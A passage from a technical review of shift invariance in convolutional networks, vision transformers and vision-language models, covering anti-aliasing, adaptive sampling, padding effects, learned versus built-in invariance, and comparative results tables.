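
The remaining inconsistency on ImageNet has a practical cause and a mathematical one. The practical cause is that Zhang left the first strided layer of several networks unblurred, since computing it at every position would have cost too much. The mathematical cause is the nonlinear function that follows. Azulay and Weiss demonstrate it with a single spike and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1:

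| Step | Spike | Sum | Spike one place to the left | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| After the blur | (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) | 16 | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0) | 16 |
| Every second value | (0, 4, 4, 0) | 8 | (1, 6, 1, 0) | 8 |
| Subtract 5, set negatives to zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |

(Their own version keeps any value above 5 at full size, which gives final sums of 0 and 6.) The blur makes the two sums equal, but the individual numbers still differ, and the threshold applies to each number separately. A 6 exceeds the threshold, but two 4s are each set to 0. Even a perfect filter, which removes every ripple too fine for the grid, leaves such differences.

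Blurring therefore guarantees equal sums only if everything after it is linear. When Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on the blurred networks, shifting a small embedded photograph by one pixel still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time. In the cropping test, the answer changed up to 20 percent of the time for untypical pictures.

A weaker promise is possible. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, build every filter from a smooth bell curve and its derivatives. Without a stride, their network is exactly invariant, like any other. With one, they prove that the pooled output F obeys

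|F(Tx) − F(x)| ≤ C |s|

for a shift T by s pixels, where C is a constant. The output cannot jump arbitrarily far after a small shift. But C grows with the number of pixels in the feature map, the brightness of the picture and the size of the weights, so the bound may be very loose. Even a small change in the output can alter the label if two labels are close.

### Choosing which positions to keep

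A conventional layer keeps the even positions whatever the picture contains. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to this fixed choice. The layer could just as well keep the odd positions, and a one-pixel shift only swaps the two sets. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, therefore make the choice depend on the responses. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever set has the larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

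In the eight-pixel example, before the shift, the even positions hold (0, 0, 0, 0) and the odd positions hold (1, 0, 0, 0), so the layer keeps the odd ones. After the shift, the even positions hold (0, 1, 0, 0) and the odd positions hold only zeros, so it keeps the even ones. The kept values add up to 1 both times. In a two-dimensional picture, the layer chooses one of four sets, and it makes that choice for all its feature maps together.

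The selected responses are identical apart from a possible shift, so a later threshold affects them in the same way. The invariance holds for any weights, and in the experiments consistency was 100 percent even before training. Aliasing still occurs, but it is the same for every shifted copy of the picture.

This is a standard form in Pitts and McCulloch's sense, and it can fail when two sets have equal norms. Among 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Chaman and Dokmanić found 2 such failures in one network and 10 in another. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) keeps the guarantee but lets training determine the rule for choosing a set, because the largest norm may not be the most useful criterion.

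Chaman and Dokmanić also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 pictures turned upside down, which none of the networks had seen in training. The consistency of a network trained on shifted pictures fell from 97.8 to 84.9 percent. The network with adaptive sampling stayed at 100 percent, giving the same answer at every shift, but it classified only 45 percent of the upside-down pictures correctly.

### Removing aliasing from every layer

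Adaptive sampling depends on the shifted picture containing the same pixel values as before, but a half-pixel shift changes those values, as McGreivy and Hakim's edge detector showed. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, tested this with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Under random half-pixel shifts, adaptive sampling reached a consistency of 93.2 percent, only slightly better than the unmodified network's 92.0 percent.

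Their own design goes back to blurring and removes the obstacle that defeats it, the nonlinear function. Setting negative numbers to zero puts a sharp corner into a smooth curve, and a corner contains ripples of unlimited fineness. Squaring is gentler. Since

cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t),

squaring a ripple produces one of half the length and nothing finer. In general, a polynomial of degree d makes the finest ripple at most d times finer, so a designer can plan for it. Each nonlinear step in the alias-free network first interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, which makes room for the new detail. It then applies a polynomial of degree 2 with learned coefficients, filters out whatever is too fine for the original grid, and returns to that grid.

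Michaeli and colleagues proved that the resulting network is invariant to circular shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel, and measured 100 percent consistency for whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. Accuracy fell by 1.08 points, most of which they attribute to a change in how the layers rescale their responses. Training took 418 hours instead of 84. The guarantee depends on the camera having removed detail too fine for its pixels, which its optics normally do.

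The alias-free design helps when an adversary can choose the shift. Michaeli and colleagues tested this by counting a picture as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every half-pixel position on a grid. Under this test, the unmodified network's accuracy dropped from 82.1 to 73.7 percent. The network with adaptive sampling dropped to 79.7 percent, while the alias-free network stayed at 81.0 percent. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the same idea to transformers that process images.

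### Designs from 2026

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, also use standard forms. Their layer finds the largest response in a feature map and centres a family of smooth ripples there that fade with distance. It measures how strongly the map matches each ripple and builds a smaller map from these numbers. A circular shift moves the largest response together with the rest of the feature map, so the smaller map stays exactly the same.

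The method gave 100 percent consistency on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. It was about one percentage point more accurate than adaptive sampling in ResNet-18, but no more accurate in the smaller ResNet-20. Both methods take roughly ten times as long as ordinary max-pooling. Singh and colleagues observed no exact ties for the largest response, but a near-tie could still make the centre jump after a slight change in the picture, as with the standard forms on the ring of four. Their pictures were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and they name the computation needed for large feature maps as the main limitation.

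Fully connected layers can also break invariance. VGG-16 ends in them, like Le Cun and colleagues' digit reader, so it would not be invariant even without strides. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added global average pooling after each group of layers. This reduced the average loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05, with almost unchanged accuracy on 160 ImageNet categories.

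The remaining strides still affected the results. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell at regular intervals as the shift grew. For pooling blocks of 2, 3 or 4 pixels, it recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the block size. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that global pooling removes the large errors but cannot by itself give stability from pixel to pixel.

| Design | Network and pictures | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) | Shifts in the test |
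|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur before subsampling (Zhang) | ResNet50, ImageNet | 89.2 → 91.3 | 76.2 → 77.0 | Crops from a larger picture |
| Adaptive sampling (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 80.4 → 100 | 64.9 → 67.1 | Circular |
| Alias-free network (Michaeli and colleagues) | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 94.8 → 100 | 82.1 → 81.0 | Circular |
| Centring on the largest response (Singh and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 100 | 92.0 → 95.5 | Circular |

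### Circular shifts and real camera movements

The perfect scores in the table all come from circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels disappears at one edge and a new one enters at the opposite edge. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, call this a realistic shift. Researchers imitate it by taking two slightly offset crops from a larger picture.

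The eight-pixel row shows why the guarantee does not carry over. Suppose a bright object lies just outside the frame on the left. When the scene moves one pixel to the right, the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), whereas a circular shift would have given (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The filter still detects the left edge of the bar, but because the ends are joined, it also detects an increase in brightness from position 7 to position 0. The sum of the feature map therefore changes from 1 to 2. This calculation has no stride, so aliasing did not cause the change. The new row is outside the orbit of the old one, and the proof covers only inputs in the same orbit.

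In a deep network, a difference at the edge also spreads inwards, because each layer's filters combine neighbouring responses. Chaman and Dokmanić repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with shifted crops and the usual border of zeros around the picture. In four networks, the consistency of adaptive sampling fell from 100 percent to between 92.5 and 95.2 percent, still higher than the 88.9 to 91.4 percent of the unmodified networks.

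Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free network with realistic shifts of one pixel. They used its internal representation of each picture to find the closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same category. For about one picture in ten, some one-pixel shift changed the closest match, compared with about four in ten for large models that have no such guarantee. The label changed for fewer than 3 percent of pictures. The failure therefore matters more to software that uses the representation than to software that only needs the label.

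Michaeli and colleagues point out that no network can guarantee the right answer for every realistic shift, because the object may leave the frame. They also note that an object moving in front of a uniform background produces the same picture as a circular shift, and so does a panoramic camera turning on the spot, because the left and right edges of its picture meet.

For realistic shifts, Shifman and Weiss give a probabilistic guarantee. Their program scores every slightly smaller crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. The score can be unrelated to the object, and even a fixed random filter works, as long as the same crop always gets the same score. After a one-pixel shift, most of the crops are still in view, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives the same input. In their setting, theory predicts an unchanged output for at least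 91 percent of pictures, even if an opponent chooses the direction of the shift. The method lowered the best models' accuracy by about one point. The method fails when the highest-scoring crop leaves the frame or when the new pixels complete a crop with a higher score.

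## Does a network recognise in a new place what it learned in another?

Many convolutional networks trained on pictures where every cup is on the left fail completely to recognise a cup on the right, although global pooling should let them do so. Information about position reaches their output through the zeros that most networks add around the picture and through a final classifier with separate weights for each location.

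### Zeros around the picture

A filter centred on a pixel at the edge of a picture extends past the edge, so most networks surround the picture with zeros. This zero padding also keeps the feature map the same size as the picture. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that it can reveal where an object lies. They put the same patch in the top left or bottom right corner of a picture and trained a network to name the corner. The network had a single layer with one 5-by-5 filter, zero padding and global max-pooling, and it classified every picture correctly.

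Suppose the eight-pixel row from before has zeros beyond its ends instead of having its ends joined. The filter is still y[i] = x[i + 1] − x[i], with negatives set to zero. A single bright pixel at position 7 gives a response of 1 at position 6, so the feature map adds up to 1. A bright pixel at position 0 would give its response at position −1, which lies outside the feature map, so the sum is 0. A classifier that receives only the sum can therefore tell the two ends of the row apart.

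Joining the ends solves the problem because the missing response then appears at position 7. Another solution, which Kayhan and van Gemert call full convolution, is to extend the feature map beyond the picture so that every filter weight is applied to every pixel.

With one small filter, the edge of an image affects only nearby pixels, but in a deep network the effect spreads inwards from layer to layer. To measure how far, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed each in one of two corners of a black square, and surrounded the square with increasingly wide black borders. A ResNet-18 could still learn to tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from any point in a 224 by 224 pixel picture to its nearest edge. A BagNet, whose responses each depend on at most 33 by 33 pixels, could not tell them apart far from the edge.

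A network that can report position might still not use it in other tasks. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with black pictures containing a red and a green block. The network had to identify which colour was on the left. In the training pictures, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was, so height predicted the answer. One set of test pictures kept this pattern and the other reversed it.

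| Treatment of the border | Accuracy with the same pattern (%) | Accuracy with the pattern reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Joined edges | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The first two networks had mostly learned to judge height. The other two could not use height, so they had to compare the colours. Joining the edges makes that comparison ambiguous, because on a ring of 32 positions a red block ten places to the left of a green one is also 22 places to its right.

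Full convolution also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, from 26.4 to 31.1 percent, when there were only 50 training pictures per category. It made little difference when data was plentiful.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) had also identified zero padding as a source of position information. Islam, Kowal and colleagues followed this up in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021). They froze trained networks and added a small read-out layer, which they trained to produce the same image for every input, a smooth ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. The rank correlation between its output and the correct ramp was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Without a trained network underneath, the correlation was 0.01. The read-out also worked on all-black pictures, so it did not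 depend on recognising sky or grass. Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation to 0.38.

These results partly conflict with those of Kayhan and van Gemert. When Islam and colleagues compared types of padding in a small network, the version without padding revealed the least about position, whereas in Kayhan and van Gemert's red and green test it revealed the most. Islam and colleagues also found that a wider border of zeros, as in full convolution, increased position information. The results probably differ because their read-out used whole feature maps, while Kayhan and van Gemert's classifier received only each map's maximum. An edge can be visible in a feature map without affecting its maximum.

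Averaging over the whole map does not necessarily remove position either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of a grid and trained a ResNet-18, with global average pooling at the end, to identify the cell. The network was correct every time, even with 49 cells. Each average comes from a different feature map, and training can make one map respond mainly to objects in the top left and another to objects in the centre, so the list of averages shows where the object is. When the researchers shuffled this list, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21 percent. In a separate test of object recognition, shuffling lowered accuracy from 82 to 70 percent.

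### A separate weight for every location

The other route is the fully connected classifier at the end of networks such as VGG16. Suppose that the last feature map r has four positions, and that the score for "cup" is

score = v[0] r[0] + v[1] r[1] + v[2] r[2] + v[3] r[3].

Training changes each weight v[i] in proportion to the response r[i]. If cups appear only on the left, every training picture of a cup gives r = (1, 0, 0, 0), and only v[0] changes. A cup on the right gives r = (0, 0, 0, 1), so its score is v[3], which still has its random starting value. The filters detect the cup on the right, but the classifier has not been trained to use a response at that position.

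### Training at one location

Random crops during training usually hide this problem. A network trained on dogs all over the picture may recognise a new dog anywhere, through trained invariance. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) studies "online" invariance, the ability to recognise an object at many locations after training on it at only one.

Their longer study, *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested seven networks on five sets of images, including handwritten digits, clothing and rendered objects. During training, each 50-by-50-pixel item appeared at the left edge of a black 224-by-224-pixel canvas. Biscione and Bowers then moved the same items around the canvas, so any errors came from the shift and not from differences between examples.

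All the networks reached at least 95 percent accuracy at the training location. Elsewhere, AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance when trained from random weights, as the four-position example predicts. Only DenseNet-121 remained accurate on most of the image sets. Biscione and Bowers suggest that this may be because each of its layers also receives the output of earlier layers, but they did not test this explanation.

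Adding global average pooling to VGG16 raised its accuracy across the canvas to 98 percent. ResNet-50 has such a layer by design but still failed. Its accuracy rose and fell across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that its strides were partly responsible. Full convolution and blurring before subsampling each improved VGG16 only slightly. Neither changes its fully connected classifier, which can still respond differently to the same features in different positions.

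Pretraining helped every network. Biscione and Bowers took versions pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on the new items at one location, and tested them elsewhere. On handwritten letters, VGG16's accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 5 percent when it started from random weights and 4 percent by chance. Pretraining also worked without photographs. After pretraining on letters at random locations, VGG16 learned digits at one location and recognised 97 percent of them across the canvas.

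Covering the canvas with objects was not enough, however. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and kept each letter within a single area. The network recognised the letters only in their own areas, and when it later learned digits at one location, it did not recognise them elsewhere. In another experiment, the letters A to S appeared everywhere except the upper right quarter. The network recognised some of these letters there if that quarter had been empty during training, but failed if it had contained the letters T to Z. Position had probably become a clue to the letter, as height was a clue to the order of the colours.

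Further training can also undo the invariance. Networks that had trained on rendered objects all over the canvas recognised at least 95 percent of them. After more training on the same objects at one location, they recognised only 80 percent across the canvas. To find out whether new objects had ever benefited from pretraining, Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' internal responses using the measure

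I = (S − U) / (1 − U),

where S is the average similarity between responses to the same object at two locations, and U is the similarity between responses to different objects. Subtracting U prevents a network from scoring well by responding to everything in the same way. If S is 0.9 and U is 0.5, for example, I is 0.8. The measure was usually below 0.2 in untrained networks. After pretraining, it averaged 0.83 for kinds of images that the networks had never trained on, and it fell again after training at one location. Poor accuracy at the end of such an experiment may therefore mean that the network learned the invariance and then lost it.

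### Human recognition after large shifts

People can recognise a newly learned object in a new place well, though not perfectly. Earlier studies had given conflicting results about how well, and in one, a monkey could no longer recognise new objects after a shift of 4 degrees of visual angle. Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, taught volunteers to sort 24 unfamiliar objects into categories A and B. The objects came in pairs with similar parts in different arrangements, one from each category, so volunteers could not identify the category from a single part. An eye tracker monitored their gaze, and the object disappeared if they looked away from the centre of the screen.

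In the hardest version, the volunteers learned the objects 9 degrees to one side of the centre and then saw them for a tenth of a second 9 degrees to the other side. This 18-degree shift is about 22 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. Ten people identified 84 percent of the objects correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Another ten people trained with half of the objects on each side, and they scored 89 percent on the new side and 97 percent on the familiar one. The samples were small, and across all the experiments Blything and colleagues excluded 17 people who did not finish the training within 90 minutes.

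They then trained VGG16 on the same objects at one location. When training started from random weights, the network recognised the objects only near that location. A version pretrained on ImageNet fell from nearly 100 percent accuracy to about 85 percent over the largest shifts, the closest match to the human results. With global average pooling, the network recognised the objects perfectly everywhere, even without pretraining. Zero padding did no harm here, presumably because objects from both categories appeared at the same location, so position could not help to separate them.

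The volunteers had spent their lives seeing other objects all over their field of view, which is comparable to pretraining. The similar scores do not show that the brain and the network use the same mechanism.

### Moving one object through a grid

Researchers can test whether a large vision-language model recognises the same object equally well everywhere in a picture, though they can't easily restrict its training to pictures with cups on the left. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) drew simple shapes in different colours and finishes and moved each one through all 81 cells of a 9-by-9 grid. They tested four vision-language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and CLIP, which matches pictures to captions and supplies the image encoder for three of the four.

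Accuracy varied across the grid. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly almost every time in the lower part of the grid, but only 83 and 90 percent of the time in the two top corners. On questions about finish, such as matte or glossy, its accuracy ranged from 81 percent near the centre to 45 percent towards the corners. Another model, Molmo, named shapes almost perfectly in every cell but one.

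More recent models show the same unevenness with photographs. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a 3-by-3 grid and asked whether any matched a caption. They moved the matching picture through all nine cells and repeated this for 10,000 captions.

| Model | Accuracy in the worst cell (%) | Accuracy in the best cell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 65.9 | 77.8 |
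| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemma3n E4B | 86.8 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 84.2 |

Every grid contained the matching picture, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would score well. The differences between cells are therefore more informative than the overall scores. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, generally varied less from cell to cell.

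Zhu and colleagues found that the image encoders represented the picture about equally well in every cell. They attribute the uneven accuracy across cells to the language model, which processes the patches in sequence, with each patch using information only from earlier ones. Adding information about the whole image to every patch raised Gemma3n's accuracy in its worst cell to 96.3 percent.

### Questions that depend on position

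A network could avoid this unevenness by discarding position, but then it could not answer "Where is the star?". Rizzoli and colleagues asked their models this question with nine possible answers, from "top left" to "bottom right". The vision-language models were correct 42 to 62 percent of the time. CLIP scored 14 percent, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing, although it recognised 95 percent of the shapes. People scored only 73 percent on a subset of the pictures, partly because their "centre" was a narrower strip than the official one.

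A network that must say whether a red or a green block is on the left should give the same answer when the whole scene moves and a different answer when the blocks swap places. If it pools its responses to red and to green separately, it gets the same totals for both orders and cannot answer. But a filter that covers both blocks can respond to red on the left of green, and the network can then pool that response over all positions. The network can therefore ignore shifts and still solve the task, provided it compares the blocks before it discards their positions.

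If a network is given positions as coordinates, it can cancel out a shift by subtracting one position from another. A cup at 30 and a plate at 80 are 50 apart, and they are still 50 apart after both move ten places to the right. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this method for any number of points, with one point as a landmark and the others measured relative to it. It also shows how a transformer can do something similar without a single landmark, by subtracting a weighted average of all the points. If the weights add up to 1 and do not change with the shift, moving every point by s also moves the average by s, so each point's position relative to the average stays the same.

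Most vision-language models encode a picture before they combine it with the question, so the encoder must preserve position even if the question is about colour. In a transformer, this depends on position codes, numbers that mark each patch's row and column. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) removed the position-dependent terms from small models trained on artificial scenes. For pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training, accuracy on left and right fell to chance, 50 percent. The models could still identify which two objects were present.

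In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the position codes in existing models so that each image patch had the column number it would have in a mirror image, while every pixel stayed in place. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers to left-right questions then matched its answers to truly mirrored pictures 93 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. After the same change, the match rate was 90 percent for Qwen3-VL 4B and 84 percent for InternVL3 2B. Removing the column codes from three models reduced their left-right accuracy to between 48 and 50 percent, but changed their up-down accuracy by less than six points.

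Because the test had only two possible answers, general disruption could have caused some of these reversals. Cui and colleagues therefore also rearranged the column numbers at random. Even when the two objects stayed in order, 17 to 44 percent of the answers changed, so disruption does play a part. The share was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the rearrangement reversed the objects. In a test with four possible answers, "left", "right", "on" and "under", mirroring the codes switched 72 to 95 percent of the left-right answers to the opposite side. Mirroring also lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models on counting questions by 16 and 18 points, although the count does not depend on which side the objects are on.

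A model can have position information and still answer wrongly. Cui and colleagues took questions that the models had answered wrongly and swapped the two objects, so that "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" became "Is the plate left or right of the cup?" The swap reverses the correct answer, but the models gave the same answer to both versions for 64 to 93 percent of these errors, across left-right and up-down questions.

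## Is shift invariance better built in or learned from data?

Shift invariance built into a network is exact for every input that meets the conditions of the proof. Learned invariance has no such proof, but in large networks it can be good enough for small shifts of ordinary photographs. Much of the evidence comes from vision transformers, which have fewer built-in constraints than convolutional networks but can match their accuracy.

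### Patches and position codes

A typical vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by the same set of weights to produce a list of numbers called a token. It adds a position code to every token because attention by itself ignores order. Without the codes, shuffling the patches would shuffle the outputs in the same way and change nothing else.

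Cutting a picture into patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so small shifts cause the same problem as in other strided layers. We can see this in the example of the bright bar by cutting the ring of eight pixels into two patches of four.

| Position of the bar | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| One place to the right | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
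| Four places to the right | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Shifting the bar by four places, the width of a patch, only swaps the two patches, but shifting it by one place produces two patches that did not exist before. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, only one in 256 shifts keeps the patches intact. Absolute position codes break equivariance even for those shifts, because the codes stay in place when the content moves.

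Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) checked each step of these networks in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*. Attention among all patches is shift-equivariant, and so are normalisation and the layers that process each token separately. But many later designs save computation in ways that break equivariance. Swin, for example, allows attention only within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. The windows and merged blocks lie on fixed grids, so a shift can separate two patches that shared a window.

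Swin's position codes can also change under a circular shift, because they depend on the distance between two patches and the shift can change that distance. If four patches occupy positions 0 to 3, the patches at 3 and 0 are three places apart. After a circular shift by one, they are at 0 and 1, only one place apart, and receive a different code.

### Transformers with an exact guarantee

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, let the picture determine the grid, as adaptive sampling does in convolutional networks. Their method cuts the picture at every possible offset, gives each resulting set of patches a score that does not depend on their order, and keeps the set with the highest score. The bar has four such sets:

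- (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

After the bar moves, the same four sets appear at different offsets, so the method keeps the same set. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues choose windows and merged blocks in a similar way and measure distances between patches around the ring.

Ding and colleagues independently developed a similar method that replaces ordinary position codes with a small convolution whose edges wrap around. The table shows the consistency of both designs on ImageNet before and after the modification.

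| Transformer | Modified by | Circular shifts (%) | Ordinary shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 86.7 → 99.98 | 92.4 → 93.2 |
| SwinV2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 87.7 → 99.98 | 93.2 → 94.0 |
| CvT-13 | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 86.9 → 100 | 92.8 → 93.4 |
| MViTv2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 90.0 → 100 | 93.9 → 94.1 |
| ViT-S | Ding and colleagues | 86.6 → 100 | – |
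| ViT-B | Ding and colleagues | 85.6 → 100 | – |
| Twins-B | Ding and colleagues | 91.3 → 100 | – |

Ties and rounding errors account for the missing 0.02 percent. Under ordinary shifts, where new pixels enter at the edge, the gain on ImageNet was less than one percentage point. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures, and CvT-13 rose from 84.7 to 96.5 percent there. The modified networks of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues processed up to 20 percent fewer pictures per second but were slightly more accurate in nearly every test.

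The guarantee is most useful against the worst possible shift. Ding and colleagues tried 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels on each of 2,000 pictures. Under the worst of these shifts for each picture, ViT-S classified 53.8 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 75.5 percent without shifts. The modified version classified 76.2 percent correctly under the worst shifts.

### Measuring learned equivariance

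The original paper on vision transformers conjectured that they are less shift-invariant than convolutional networks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, tested this with two transformers and four convolutional networks that they had fine-tuned on photographs of cars and dogs. When they moved the crop by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically, accuracy fell only slightly in both families. However, accuracy can miss changes in individual predictions, because it stays the same if a shift makes one correct answer wrong and one wrong answer right.

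Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, used a more sensitive measure. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network begins to violate equivariance when its input begins to move. If T_t shifts the picture by a distance t, and T′_t is the matching change in the output, it is

Lf(x) = d/dt [T′_−t f(T_t x)] at t = 0.

We shift the picture slightly, run the network, undo the shift in the output, and measure how quickly the result departs from the original output as the shift grows. If the output is meant to be invariant, we skip the undo step.

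Suppose the bar on the ring slides to the right by a fraction t of a pixel, so that the row becomes (0, 0, 1 − t, 1, t, 0, 0, 0). The filter from before, y[i] = x[i + 1] − x[i] with negatives set to zero, gives 1 − t at position 1 and t at position 2. Their sum is 1 for every t, so its derivative is 0. A stride of 2 keeps only the response at position 2, so the sum becomes t and its derivative is 1.

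Gruver and colleagues squared this derivative and averaged it over pictures and outputs to get one error value for each network. The chain rule also splits the derivative into contributions from each layer's own violation, enlarged or reduced by the layers after it. Much of the error in convolutional networks came from strides and nonlinear functions, while cutting the picture into patches contributed most in transformers.

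They then compared 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. Some transformers were more shift-equivariant than many convolutional networks. Larger models, more training data and newer training methods reduced the error at least as much as blurring before subsampling did. Some of these training methods, such as blending two training pictures into one, have no obvious connection with shifts.

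This result is less surprising given that strides and aliasing make ordinary convolutional networks only partly equivariant to shifts. Gruver and colleagues compared learned equivariance with this partial kind, so their findings do not count against exact designs such as the alias-free network. The Lie derivative describes only very small movements, but they found similar trends when they repeated the comparison with shifts of up to ten pixels.

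The networks' learned equivariance was weaker on test photographs than on training photographs, and weaker still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers. Azulay and Weiss had found the same dependence on familiar pictures in convolutional networks four years earlier.

Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. The transformer misclassified 1.14 percent of the test digits, while networks with built-in rotation equivariance misclassified between 0.68 and 2.28 percent. The training rotations covered the full circle, so the test included no angles outside the training range.

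### Why the label survives when the closest match changes

Shifman and Weiss tested whether training on huge collections of pictures removes sensitivity to small shifts. They used OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled pictures. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pictures that kept their label, or their closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same category, after a one-pixel shift like that from moving a camera.

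| Network | Closest match, random shift | Closest match, worst shift | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0 | 46.3 | 94.5 | 86.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 65.6 | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 82.0 | 57.0 | 94.4 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.8 | 62.4 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| Alias-free network | 96.5 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 97.3 |

For DINOv2, the same experiment can yield a failure rate of 2 percent or 38 percent. Part of the difference comes from the choice of shift. Each picture has eight one-pixel shifts, counting diagonals, and the worst-case test records a failure if any tested shift changes the result. If DINOv2's failures were independent, a failure rate of 15 percent per shift would produce at least one failure in 73 percent of pictures across eight shifts. The actual figure is 38 percent, so the failures are probably concentrated in certain pictures.

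The other part comes from how finely the test divides the outputs. A label changes only if the representation crosses the boundary between two categories. The closest match can change after a much smaller movement, because 1,300 pictures of golf balls may include several that resemble the original almost equally well. If two candidates have distances of 0.300 and 0.301, a tiny change in the representation can reverse their order. This would matter little to a program that sorts photographs into albums but could matter a great deal to one that searches for near-duplicates.

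DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L had similar accuracy, 84.1 and 83.5 percent, and ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable on all four measures although it was trained only on ImageNet. This agrees with Gruver and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts equivariance better than architecture does. The alias-free network was much more stable than expected from its accuracy of 74.9 percent, even though its invariance is proven only for circular shifts.

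Shifman and Weiss's repair, which passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network, gives a guarantee for camera-like shifts that depends on simple counting. In a picture n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide can start at n − k + 1 positions along each side. If the picture may move by up to Δ pixels in any direction, the chance that every version yields the same highest-scoring crop is

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

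provided that the highest score is equally likely to occur anywhere. For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the original and shifted pictures contain 87 different positions along each side, and 83 of them appear in every version. The result is (83/87)², or 91 percent. At nine pixels, it falls to 42 percent.

In practice, the closest match stayed the same more often than this, because different crops often lead to the same match. With crop selection, DINOv2 kept its closest match under the worst one-pixel shift for 95 percent of pictures. At nine pixels, the figure was 63 percent, compared with 27 percent without crop selection. Smaller crops improve stability but remove information that the classifier may need. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

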